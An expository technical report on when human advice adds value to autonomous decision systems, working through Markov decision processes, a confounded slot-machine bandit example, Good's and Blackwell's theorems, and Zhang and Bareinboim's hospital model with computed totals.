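# Can humans be taken out of the loop of autonomous decision systems?

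## What it means for a human to be in the loop, and when advice is worth nothing

An autonomous decision system is a machine that chooses its actions based on its own observations, without waiting for a person to approve each one. A human is "in the loop" when they still take part in those choices. As such systems improve, the person begins to look like a burden, which raises the question of whether the system would do as well alone. The answer depends largely on what the person was contributing.

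The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives office climate control as an example of a system that can reasonably run by itself. The system sets the air conditioning from sensors for temperature, occupancy and energy use, and nobody checks the individual decisions. Suppose a caretaker walks the floors every morning and says how he would set each thermostat. If he goes only by the temperature and the number of people in the room, his advice cannot improve the controller's choice, because the controller already has that information. His advice might improve it if he has noticed a window wedged open, which the sensors don't measure.

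### Teacher, adviser, supervisor

A person can help an autonomous decision system in three different roles. The first is the teacher, who works while the system is still learning. People usually have this role in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes engineers who move a household robot between simulation, practice environments and real houses, adjust its reward as they go, and step in before it breaks something. In this literature, "advice" often means teaching too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a definition of human advice as signals that a teacher sends to the learner without performing the task.

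Human teachers are expensive and get tired. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant human vigilance limits how long and on what scale robots can train, and they replace the human corrector with an automatic one. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent decides when to interrupt the learning robot and what to do instead, and a human takes over only as a safety backstop. Replacing the human makes sense if teaching was all they did. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, spell out the underlying assumption that the human has no additional value once the agent has learned its model, and so can be removed.

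An adviser, by contrast, is useful, if at all, while the system runs. The adviser states the action he or she would take if left to decide, called the intended action, x′. The agent observes x′ and then picks the executed action, x, which may be the same or different. For example, a physician says "I would give the drug", and the software receives this statement before deciding whether to give it. The adviser needs no authority, since the agent may override the advice.

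Supervisors have authority over the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, defines oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Other arrangements involve people less. At the highest level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. One level down, the agent seeks approval for consequential actions. A veto directly changes the action that is executed, whatever the agent would have preferred, and theorists can model it as a formal game between person and machine.

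One person can fill two of these roles with a single act. Abel and colleagues describe a simulated agent crossing a grid with lava pits. When it tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move, leaves it on its old square and sends it a reward of −200 or worse. This both vetoes the move and teaches the agent, which becomes less likely to try again even though it gets no sign that a human was involved. The roles still need separate treatment, but common definitions combine them. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, for instance, covers guidance, error correction and final decisions in one sentence.

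### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known terms for the human role come from weapons policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the US Department of Defense's categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can engage targets by itself, while operators monitor it and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Civilian usage follows the same pattern. In examples from datos.gob.es, an official who signs each benefit decision drafted by software is in the loop, and an analyst who can reverse a bank's automatic block on a suspicious payment is on the loop.

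These categories sort systems by who has the power to decide, not by whether the person knows anything useful. An official who signs every draft unread is in the loop but adds no information, which is one reason the EDPS warns that including a human does not ensure better outcomes. The caretaker whose remarks the controller weighs and often ignores may add a lot of information, even though he has no power to decide. The value of advice depends on the information it adds, so "out of the loop" here means that the agent decides only from its own observations.

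Some writers use "human in the loop" too broadly for this report. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an argument by Taylor that all reinforcement learning has a human in the loop, from the design of the problem to the deployment of the solution. Somebody does have to write down the goal, but this usage would make the answer to the report's question "no" by definition, and would not help a hospital decide whether to keep consulting its physicians.

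### The standard model of repeated decisions

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a small robot that collects empty cans, which illustrates the basic vocabulary. The state is the agent's situation, here whether the robot's battery is high or low. The actions are the things it can do: search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or recharge. The reward is a number whose total over time the agent is meant to maximise, here the number of cans collected. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, such as the chance that an hour of searching drains the battery. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "search when high, recharge when low".

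Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a can collected ten steps from now counts as about 0.35 of a can collected now. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

Together, these pieces make a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so how the battery came to be low doesn't affect them (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

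In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The model therefore also includes the possible observations and the probability of each in every state. For example, a can-collecting robot is in a POMDP if its battery gauge is broken and it has to guess its charge from how fast its wheels turn. If the observation always equals the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

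### Outcomes people choose and outcomes chance assigns

Data about what people did can mislead an agent about what its own actions would do, so we need one more piece of notation. Y is an outcome, and Y_x is what that outcome would have been if action x had been taken, regardless of what anyone actually did. For one patient, Y_1 is the outcome under treatment 1 and Y_0 is the outcome under treatment 0, and only one of them ever occurs.

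Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments. Whether a patient recovers depends on the treatment and on age, rescaled so that patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under treatment 0, everyone below 0.4 recovers. Under treatment 1, the cut-off is a little lower, say 0.3. Treatment 0 is therefore better, with a recovery rate of 40% against 30%. However, the physicians give treatment 0 only to patients above 0.8, who recover under neither treatment, and give everyone else treatment 1. The clinic's records therefore show a recovery rate of 0% under treatment 0 and 37.5% under treatment 1, and an agent that learned from them would pick the worse treatment. Assigning treatments at random would break the link between age and treatment and reveal the true rates of 40% and 30%.

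The records give P(Y | X = x), the probability of an outcome among people for whom somebody chose x, while the lottery gives P(Y_x), the probability of that outcome when x is imposed. An agent that sets the action itself needs P(Y_x). The two can also differ widely in repeated decisions. In an inventory example from Bareinboim and colleagues, leaving an empty store unstocked earns an average of 0.1 a day when the manager chooses to do so and 0.82 when an automated rule imposes it. So the claim that an agent "knows the dynamics" has to mean that it knows the probabilities that hold when it acts.

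### Why the baseline value is exactly zero

The value of advice is the best reward attainable with the advice minus the best attainable without it. This is never negative for an agent that uses advice well, because the agent can ignore it. Koller states in *Value of Perfect Information* that an observation is worth nothing if and only if the decision rule that was optimal without it is still optimal with it. The same information can therefore be worth something for one decision and nothing for another. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* gives a fire-alarm example in which a sensor for tampering could add up to 1.7 to expected utility, but information about tampering is worth 0 for the decision whether to check for smoke.

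Now suppose that the agent knows the reward and the dynamics, sees the whole state, and can compute without limit. Let V(s) be the largest discounted reward it can expect from state s onward, and let Q(s, x) be what it can expect if it takes action x now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, x) = r(s, x) + γ · Σ_z T(z | s, x) · V(z),

where r is the expected immediate reward, z runs over the possible next states, and T gives their probabilities. V(s) is simply the largest Q(s, x) over all actions. Since the agent knows r and T and has unlimited computation, it can work out every Q. Since it sees s, it knows which of them apply, and takes the action with the highest.

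The adviser now announces x′. This can improve the agent's choice only if it changes the ranking of the actions. But Q does not depend on x′, because once s and x are fixed, the reward and the odds of the next state are the same whatever the adviser said. (If they were not, the adviser would be responding to something that affects the outcome but is missing from s, so the agent would not be seeing the whole state.) The best action is therefore the same for every x′, so the old rule is still optimal and the value of advice is zero.

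An agent that sees the full state cannot beat the best fixed rule by tracking an adviser's record and following him on good days. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) states the classical theorem that a discounted MDP without further constraints always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, involves no randomness, and is best from every starting point. No other policy does better, even if it uses the whole history or chooses actions at random. The theorem covers advice because, to an agent that sees the full state, an adviser's remark is a kind of random signal, perhaps a biased one. Zhang and Bareinboim prove a matching result for humans who react only to what the agent also observes.

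The can-collecting robot shows the sums. Let γ be 0.9. With a high battery, searching brings 2.9 cans on average and leaves the battery high or low with equal odds. With a low battery it brings nothing on balance, because the penalty for being rescued with a flat battery cancels the cans, and the battery again ends up high or low with equal odds. Waiting brings 1 can and leaves the battery as it was. Recharging brings none and makes it high. If the robot searches when high and recharges when low, then V(high) = 2.9 + 0.9 × (½ V(high) + ½ V(low)) and V(low) = 0.9 × V(high), which gives 20 and 18. The value of each action, followed by the same policy from then on, is:

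| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Low | 17.1 | 17.2 | 18 |

No entry in a row beats the policy's own choice, so the policy is optimal. (The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* finds the same policy with its basic settings.) If a caretaker who reads the same gauge calls out "search" when the battery is low, searching is still worth 17.1 and recharging 18. If he calls out "recharge" instead, the values are the same and the robot still recharges. His advice is therefore worth nothing to this robot, even if he always names the best action.

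If the human always says "search" and the robot always obeys, the robot's expected total from a high battery falls from 20 to 15.95. So a binding instruction can make the robot do worse, even though advice it may override does no harm here.

### Four assumptions

The argument that advice is worth nothing holds only if the agent sees the state, the computation is feasible, the stated reward is the right one, and the model is correct. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion no longer follows, but a human would not necessarily help.

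The assumption that the agent has enough computation is the easiest to doubt. Grand-Clément notes that most algorithms for discounted MDPs take time that grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so far-sighted agents need much more computation. The number of states grows faster still, doubling with each yes-or-no feature, so thirty features give more than a billion states. An agent that cannot finish the computation may have some use for a person's rough idea of the answer.

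People write the reward, and they can get it wrong. Abel and colleagues point out that designers usually code it by hand before learning starts, and that it must give an accurate value to any state the agent might reach. A robot that earns a point for each can it collects will also earn one for taking a full can off somebody's desk. The table above would still be correct about how that robot can collect points.

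Errors in the model can be just as damaging. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. An agent that believes p is 0.6 when it is 0.4 will choose the wrong action every time. Robust planning, the subject of his notes, prepares for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics, but this helps only if the set includes the true dynamics. The EDPS cites the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, a combination poorly represented in its training data.

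The remaining requirement is seeing the state, which is easy to confuse with knowing the dynamics. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) distinguishes problems with known dynamics from those in which the agent has only samples of past transitions. A teacher can help an agent move from the second kind to the first, but teaching cannot repair a broken gauge. A robot that has the whole table above but cannot tell which row it is in searches every time, and so also gets 15.95 instead of 20. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) makes the general point that in an MDP a single policy based on the current state can be best in every state, while in a POMDP a policy based on the current observation generally cannot.

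Zhang and Bareinboim give a medical example. A hospital gives its software the full reward function and the full dynamics of a patient's illness, but for privacy reasons withholds the patient's mood and wealth. Both affect how well the treatment works. The physician can see them, and they influence which treatment she intends to give.

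## How a person's intended choice can reveal what the agent cannot see

The physician's intended treatment can therefore give the hospital's software information about facts it cannot see. This is easiest to follow in a single decision, where nobody has to plan for later states. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) works through such a case with an invented casino. In a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly picks among options whose payouts it does not know at first. A confounder is a factor that affects both the choice and the outcome.

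### The greedy casino

A casino has two slot machines and wants to pay out as little as possible. Its researchers find that they can predict which machine a player will go to from whether the player is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Sober players go to machine 1 when the lights are off and to machine 2 when they blink. Drunk players do the reverse. Half the players are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and the two are unrelated. The players don't know that either one affects their choice.

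The casino then installs machines that sense whether a player is drunk and set the odds to exploit these habits:

| Player | Lights | Machine the player is drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination have a 10% chance of winning half the time and a 20% chance the other half, so they win 15% of the time on average. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, and the state sends inspectors, who pay players from the casino floor to try a machine picked at random. Players sent to machine 1 meet the four situations equally often, with win rates of 10%, 50%, 20% and 40%, so they win 30% of the time on average. Machine 2 also averages 30%. The casino passes the inspection,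 although its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

A player drawn to machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. If he plays machine 2 instead, he wins 50% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, or 45% on average. The average is the same for a player drawn to machine 2 who plays machine 1 instead. Players who go against their inclination therefore win three times as often as those who follow it.

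Random assignment yields 30% because it sends half the players to the machine they were inclined to choose, where they win 15% of the time, and half to the other, where they win 45% of the time. When Bareinboim and colleagues retell the example in their 2026 introduction, they at one point give 0.15 as the expected reward of imposing either machine. This is a slip, since 0.15 is the rate for players left to themselves, and their payout table lists 0.3 for imposed play.

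Suppose software now picks the machine but can't detect drunkenness or the lights. An autonomous agent can do no better than 30%, however long it experiments, because both machines win 30% of the time on average. An advice-taking agent asks each player which machine he was about to play, sends him to the other one, and wins 45% of the time. The value of advice is therefore 0.15 wins per play. In simulations by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the players' inclinations finished about 150 wins short of the best possible result over 1,000 plays, or about 0.15 per play.

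Nobody could win more than 45% of the time here, even by watching both the player and the lights, because the better machine pays out 50% of the time in two of the four situations and 40% in the other two. The player's inclination is enough to make the best choice because it reveals which machine is worse for him at that moment, even though it does not reveal whether he is drunk.

### The decision rule and the inequality

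An autonomous agent compares actions by E[Y_x], the average outcome when x is imposed on everyone. The advice-taking agent compares them by E[Y_x | x′], the average outcome of x among people who intended x′. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl named the second rule the regret decision criterion because using it means asking in advance whether the person would regret following their inclination. The 2026 introduction renames it the counterfactual decision criterion because it is based on what would happen if the person did something other than what they are about to do.

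The two averages are linked. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, write the first as a weighted sum of the second:

E[Y_x] = Σ_x′ P(x′) · E[Y_x | x′],

where P(x′) is the share of occasions on which the person intends x′. The autonomous agent has to pick one x for all these occasions. The advice-taking agent can pick a different x for each x′. On any group of occasions, the best action for that group does at least as well as any given action. This remains true after weighting the groups and adding them up, so

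Σ_x′ P(x′) · max_x E[Y_x | x′] ≥ max_x E[Y_x].

The value of advice is the left side minus the right side. If x* is the best single action, this value is the average amount by which x* falls short of the best action for each x′. No shortfall can be negative, so the average is zero only if x* is a best action after every piece of advice the person ever gives. The inequality is therefore strict exactly when no single action is best after every piece of advice. In the casino, machine 1 can serve as x*. It falls short by 0.30 for the half of players who are drawn to it and by nothing for the other half, so the value of advice is 0.15.

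The result does not depend on the ties between machines in the casino's symmetrical payouts. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show this with a second set of payouts that has no ties. Players left to themselves win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, so machine 1 looks better in the records. In a randomised trial, machine 1 wins 35% of the time and machine 2 wins 37.5%, so machine 2 looks better. But players drawn to machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and players drawn to machine 2 would win 30% on machine 1. Everyone should again switch, which wins 45% of the time on average, so the advice adds 0.075 wins per play compared with sending everyone to machine 2. Sending everyone to the same machine, based on either the records or the trial, puts half the players on the machine where they win less often.

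Advice can also predict the outcome very well and still be useless to the agent. Suppose players lean towards machine 1 on nights when both machines win more often, with machine 1 winning 50% of the time and machine 2 winning 60%. On other nights the rates are 20% and 30%. A player's inclination helps predict his chances, but machine 2 is better either way, so knowing the inclination doesn't help the agent choose. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) draws a related distinction using d-separation, a test for whether any open path in a causal diagram connects two variables. Observing the person's choice has no value if all the relevant paths are closed, but might have some if one is open.

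### Advisers who are usually wrong

The casino's players name the worse machine every time, but they are exactly as useful to the agent as an adviser who always named the better one. The agent reverses the players' choices, whereas it would follow the adviser's. Swapping "1" and "2" turns either one's statement into the other's. The inequality uses x′ only to sort occasions into groups, so renaming the groups does not affect it.

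With more than two options, knowing that the adviser is wrong doesn't tell the agent which option is best. Forney and colleagues extend the casino example to four machines, where each combination of drunkenness and lights draws the player to a different machine. Players left alone win 20% of the time, and random assignment wins 40%. Avoiding the intended machine and picking one of the other three at random would win about 47%. The agent can do better because the intended machine reveals both hidden factors exactly, and for each combination one machine wins 60% of the time. An agent that knows the win rates for each intention can send every player to that machine.

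Advice becomes less useful as it becomes more random. In the two-machine example, suppose a player misreports his inclination one time in five. If the agent reverses his report, it now wins 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 39% of the time. If he misreports half the time, the figure falls to 30% and the advice is worthless. If he misreports every time, the advice is again worth the full 15 percentage points, because the agent can do what he says.

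An adviser swayed by irrelevant facts adds nothing either. If a player picks machines by his lucky number, the players who intend machine 1 are no different from the rest, so E[Y_x | x′] equals E[Y_x] for every x′, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. An expert's knowledge helps only if it affects her recommendation. If she always gives the same one, every occasion falls into a single group and the agent cannot tell them apart.

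The agent must also know whether a person is reporting a first impulse or a final choice. Forney and colleagues define intent as the choice that a person's circumstances, including the hidden ones, would produce before anyone intervenes. People may change their minds several times before acting, and Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final choice as the intended action. A gambler who has worked out the casino's trick might reverse his first impulse before speaking. If the agent then reversed his stated choice, it would send him back to the machine that wins 15% of the time. The agent's estimates of E[Y_x | x′] are good only as long as people keep arriving at the choices they report in the same way.

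### Free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

The inequality is much older than the casino example. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces it through a debate about why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised the problem in 1957 with a bet on a horse. The probability that the horse wins given its jockey and the probability given many more facts may both be correct, so Ayer asked why a gambler should rely on the second.

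I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967 that making an observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided that observing doesn't itself reduce its utility. The agent chooses among several acts, whose results depend on which of several hypotheses is true. If it chooses without observing, it must pick one act for all possible observations, and its expected utility is the maximum of a sum. If it observes first, it can pick an act for each observation, and its expected utility is a sum of maxima, which is never less than the maximum of the sum. This is the value-of-advice inequality, with the hidden state in place of the hypotheses and the intended action in place of the observation.

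Torsell says that the inequality is strict unless the set of best acts is identical for every observation. This slightly overstates how often the observation helps. If the two machines tie after one piece of advice and machine 2 is better after the other, the sets differ, but the agent loses nothing by always playing machine 2.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that was not published in his lifetime, and L. J. Savage proved another version in 1954. Torsell writes about Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who made a closely related argument in 1931. She gives the example of a card lying face down. If it was drawn from a full pack, the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. If it has a mark on its back, and one marked card in five is a court card, the chance is 1/5. The mark is evidence about the card's face even though it doesn't affect it,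 and a gambler's inclination is evidence about the machines in the same way.

Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free and that the agent interprets it correctly, but human advice may not meet either condition. A physician's time costs money, and an agent can misjudge what her advice means. If the casino's software followed players' inclinations on the assumption that they know what they are doing, it would win 15%, half of what it could win by ignoring them.

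Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl recognised that a person's unexecuted choice is evidence and showed that ordinary experiments discard it. Each player the inspectors tested was about to play a particular machine. The inspectors assigned machines at random and recorded only the results, so they averaged over the players' intended choices, the one fact that would have distinguished the machines. A bigger trial of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of 30%.

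### Is the intended action just one more input?

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, argued that if the player's intention can be measured, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the agent sees some side information before each choice. On this view, the agent needs no special theory and could treat the intention like a temperature reading or a patient's age.

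The authors largely agreed. They accepted in their reply that standard methods for contextual bandits succeed if they treat the intention as a context, and said this was the essence of their proposal. In their simulations, most of the gain came from using the intention at all. A standard algorithm that received it as an extra input fell about 11 wins short of the best possible result over 1,000 plays, compared with 150 for the algorithm that ignored it. The authors' own algorithm fell only about 1 short, but it also used the casino's records, and the reviewer objected that the other algorithm did not have them.

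Bareinboim and colleagues nevertheless maintain that an intention differs from an ordinary input. A patient's age is the same whether a physician or a lottery picks the treatment, but an intended action appears in the data only if someone lets the person form an intention and records it before intervening. When people act freely, their intended and executed actions coincide, so one column of data holds both. When a lottery or a machine takes over, that column holds only the executed action, and the intention is lost unless a second column records it.

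The reviewer's objection is correct about the value of advice, but it does not weaken the argument. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* makes the same kind of comparison. It treats the person's natural choice as an ordinary variable and defines its "value of observation" as the expected outcome of a policy that uses it minus that of a policy that does not. The distinction matters for data collection. If a hospital automates prescribing and stops asking its physicians what they would have done, it cannot later find out whether their answers would have improved its decisions. The record of executed actions cannot replace those answers, because the software's choices carry no information about facts the software did not have access to.

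### Could a sensor replace the person?

Another reviewer doubted the casino example because one could observe drunkenness and blinking lights, and then it would be easy to beat 30%. The casino's machines already detect drunk players. If a person's advice is valuable only because it reflects hidden facts, it may be better to measure those facts than to ask the person.

This is right in principle, and a classical result in statistics explains why. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, discussed a way of ranking sources of information in which one is more informative than another if, for every possible decision problem, it allows any result that the other allows. Blackwell's theorem, as stated in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, makes it unnecessary to check every problem. The first source is at least as informative as the second if and only if one could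 produce the second from the first by adding randomness. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that two such methods of comparison are equivalent and removed the restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

A person's intended action, x′, depends on the hidden facts, the person's habits, and perhaps some whim. If an agent's sensors could measure every relevant fact the person responds to, the agent could imitate the person's advice, x′, by applying the same habits and adding random variation for the whim. Blackwell's theorem then implies that the sensors are at least as useful as the person for every decision. Given the sensor readings w, E[Y_x | w, x′] equals E[Y_x | w], so the value of the advice is zero.

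The argument requires sensors for all the relevant facts, though, and measuring only some of them can help little or not at all. Suppose the software in the two-machine casino has a breathalyser but cannot detect the lights. On either machine, a sober player wins 10% or 50% of the time, depending on the lights, and a drunk player wins 20% or 40%. Both machines still average 30% for sober and drunk players alike, so the breathalyser does not help. A light sensor alone raises the win rate to 35%, because machine 2 averages 35% and machine 1 averages 25% when the lights are off, and the reverse is true when they blink. With both devices the software wins 45% of the time, the same rate it gets by asking the player which machine they intend to play.

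Blackwell's ranking also leaves many pairs of sources unranked. Neither the light sensor nor the player's inclination can be produced from the other by adding randomness, so which is more useful depends on the payouts, and in the casino the inclination is more useful. If machine 1 instead paid out only when the lights were off and machine 2 only when they blinked, the light sensor would always identify the winning machine, while the inclination would be worthless because half the players drawn to each machine would be facing blinking lights.

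Someone also has to know what to measure. The casino found its two factors by studying its customers, who could not have named them. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl point out that analysts usually leave such factors out because they do not know about them, which is why experimenters randomise. An agent can use a person's intention without identifying the factors behind it, as long as it has learned how each action turns out for each intention. Sometimes the facts are known but the agent is not allowed to see them, as with the privacy rule in Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital example. The physician's advice then reveals some of the protected information, and the hospital may have to consider whether the rule should cover the advice too.

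A sensor can replace the person when we know which facts are relevant, can measure them and are allowed to, and when the equipment costs less than asking. For example, a contact switch on each window could replace the office caretaker who notices a wedged-open window, if open windows are all he notices.

The same reasoning applies to replacing the human adviser with a second program. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that hidden reasons lie mainly behind human choices, since people can be unaware of what causes them. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learning agent with access to the program will probably know what causes the program's choices. A program that reads only the agent's own data therefore adds nothing for an agent with unlimited computation. A program with a camera that the agent lacks could be as useful as a person, but the agent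 would gain even more from seeing the camera's pictures itself.

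## Formal results for repeated decisions

The casino's software makes one choice per player, and that choice doesn't affect the next player. A hospital's software treats the same patient over many visits, so the drug it chooses today affects the patient's condition at the next visit. *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) extends the casino argument to repeated decisions like the hospital's. *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) summarizes the results in a short abstract, and *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) has the most general model and the fullest proofs.

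### What the human and the agent each see

At each step of the model, the human and the agent both see an observed state s, but only the human sees a hidden state u. The human forms an intended action x′ = π_h(s, u), where π_h is her decision policy. The agent then picks the executed action x. The reward and the next observed and hidden states depend on s, u and x, with some randomness.

Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the human and the agent face the same reward and dynamics, and that the intended action has no effect of its own. Under the second assumption, a physician's opinion changes the patient's health only if it changes the treatment. The model therefore leaves out patients who recover partly because they trust their physician's word, and physicians who think less carefully once a machine makes the final choice.

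The simplest version of the model is the Markov decision process with unobserved confounders, or MDPUC. In an MDPUC, each step has new hidden facts, which are random and independent of the earlier ones. They affect only that step's intended action and reward, and the next observed state.

### Two agents and two theorems

The autonomous agent chooses each action using all the states observed so far and its own past actions. The advice-taking agent has the same information plus every intended action up to and including the current one. Both know the model and have unlimited computation, so the comparison is between the best policies available to each.

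The first theorem is that the best advice-taking policy never earns less than the best autonomous policy in any environment the model can describe. This holds even if the human decides badly because, as with a single decision, the agent can ignore the advice and follow any autonomous policy.

By the second theorem, the autonomous agent and the advice-taking agent do equally well if the human reacts only to what the agent also observes. In that case, the autonomous agent can follow the best advice-taking policy by simulating the human's advice. At each step, it looks at the observed state, draws advice at random with the same probabilities as the human would have given it, and passes this to the policy. The human's advice would have given the agent no information about the hidden state, and neither does the simulated advice, so the expected rewards are the same. The autonomous agent can therefore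 match the best advice-taking policy, and by the first theorem it cannot do better.

Neither theorem quantifies the value of advice when the human does react to hidden facts, so Zhang and Bareinboim use an example for that.

### A physician who does worse than chance

A patient visits the hospital regularly. At each visit the physician measures the patient's level of corticosteroid, a type of hormone, as low or high, and decides whether to give a drug. The reward is 1 if the patient then counts as healthy and 0 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. The physician also notices whether the patient is in a good or bad mood and wealthy or poor. The software receives only the hormone level.

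Mood and wealth are each a fair coin flip at every visit. This is odd for wealth, since it means that a patient can be rich in March and poor in April, but the simplest version of the model requires it. Zhang and Bareinboim's appendix gives the chance of a healthy result in each case, rearranged here:

| Hormone level | Mood | Wealth | Physician intends to | Healthy if she decides | Healthy if software does the opposite |
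|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Wealthy | Withhold | 20% | 90% |
| Low | Good | Poor | Give | 20% | 90% |
| Low | Bad | Wealthy | Give | 30% | 80% |
| Low | Bad | Poor | Withhold | 30% | 80% |
| High | Good | Wealthy | Give | 20% | 70% |
| High | Good | Poor | Withhold | 20% | 70% |
| High | Bad | Wealthy | Withhold | 10% | 80% |
| High | Bad | Poor | Give | 10% | 80% |

The physician picks the worse option in all eight cases. On average, her patients are healthy 25% of the time when the hormone level is low and 15% when it is high.

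The software cannot distinguish between the four cases at each hormone level. If it gives the drug to every patient with a low level, the four chances are 90%, 20%, 30% and 80%, which average 55%. Withholding the drug from all of them also averages 55%. At a high level, either choice averages 45%. So the software does much better than the physician, but the immediate result gives no reason to prefer either treatment.

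If the software takes the physician's intended choice as input and does the opposite, 85% of patients with a low level and 75% of those with a high level are healthy. As in the casino, her intention shows which choice is worse without revealing the hidden facts.

### The published totals

Zhang and Bareinboim computed the best policies from the full model and simulated them. They report these total rewards without explaining what length of treatment they cover. Their 2017 paper offers a clue, since it defines its own total as the reward over 250 episodes. If an episode is 100 visits, the total covers 25,000 visits, and most of the 2022 figures then follow from the appendix tables:

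| Who decides | Published total | Healthy visits, calculated from the tables | Calculated total for 25,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 4,649 | 18.6% | 4,650 |
| Random choice | 12,147 | 48.6% | 12,150 |
| Autonomous agent | 12,162 | 50.0% | 12,500 |
| Advice-taking agent | 19,650 | 78.6% | 19,650 |

The calculation needs one correction to the appendix, which also gives the effect of treatment on the hormone level at the next visit. The caption describes these figures as the chance that the next level is low, but the published totals fit only if they are the chance that it is high. With that correction, a patient with a low level has a 90% chance of a high level at the next visit without the drug and a 70% chance with it. For a patient with a high level, the chances are 30% without the drug and 80% with it. Under random treatment, patients then have a high level at 64% of visits,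 and 0.36 × 55% + 0.64 × 45% = 48.6%.

Only the autonomous agent's total doesn't fit. Zhang and Bareinboim conclude that this agent does no better than chance, but it should do slightly better. It can give the drug when the level is low and withhold it when the level is high. This doesn't improve the immediate result, but it reduces the share of visits with a high level from 64% to 50%, so patients are healthy at 50% of visits. The same is true, with different numbers, if the caption is right. The value of advice in this example is therefore about 0.286 healthy results per visit, rather than the 0.3 from a comparison with random treatment.

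More memory would not help the autonomous agent, because a patient's mood and wealth change at random between visits and can't be inferred from the patient's history. Zhang and Bareinboim also gave the agent a planner for partially observed problems, which can use the whole history, and the agent's total was 12,164.

### Adding the intended action to the state

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best advice-taking policy in an MDPUC needs only the current observed state and the human's current intended action, not the earlier history. Past hidden facts affect the future only through the observed state they led to, and they are independent of the current hidden facts.

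The agent can therefore treat the pair (s, x′) as the state of a larger MDP. With two hormone levels and two possible intentions, the physician example has four states instead of two, and any standard MDP method can solve it. Let Q(s, x′, x) be the largest discounted reward the agent can expect if the state is s, the human intends x′ and the agent executes x. Then

Q(s, x′, x) = E[Y_x | s, x′] + γ · Σ_{z, x″} P(z, x″ | s, x′, x) · max_y Q(z, x″, y),

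where z is the next observed state, x″ is what the human will intend there, and y is the agent's next action. This is the ordinary equation for Q with the intended action added in two places. The immediate reward now depends on x′, because the human's intention is evidence about the hidden facts. The agent also has to predict the human's next intention as well as the next state, since it will hear that intention before it acts.

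Suppose the patient's hormone level is low and the physician would withhold the drug. With γ = 0.99 and the corrected reading of the table, giving the drug is worth 78.66 and withholding it is worth 78.04. Today's result accounts for 0.60 of the difference of about 0.62, and the better chance of a low level next time accounts for the rest. From the same starting point, the best autonomous policy is worth about 50.0.

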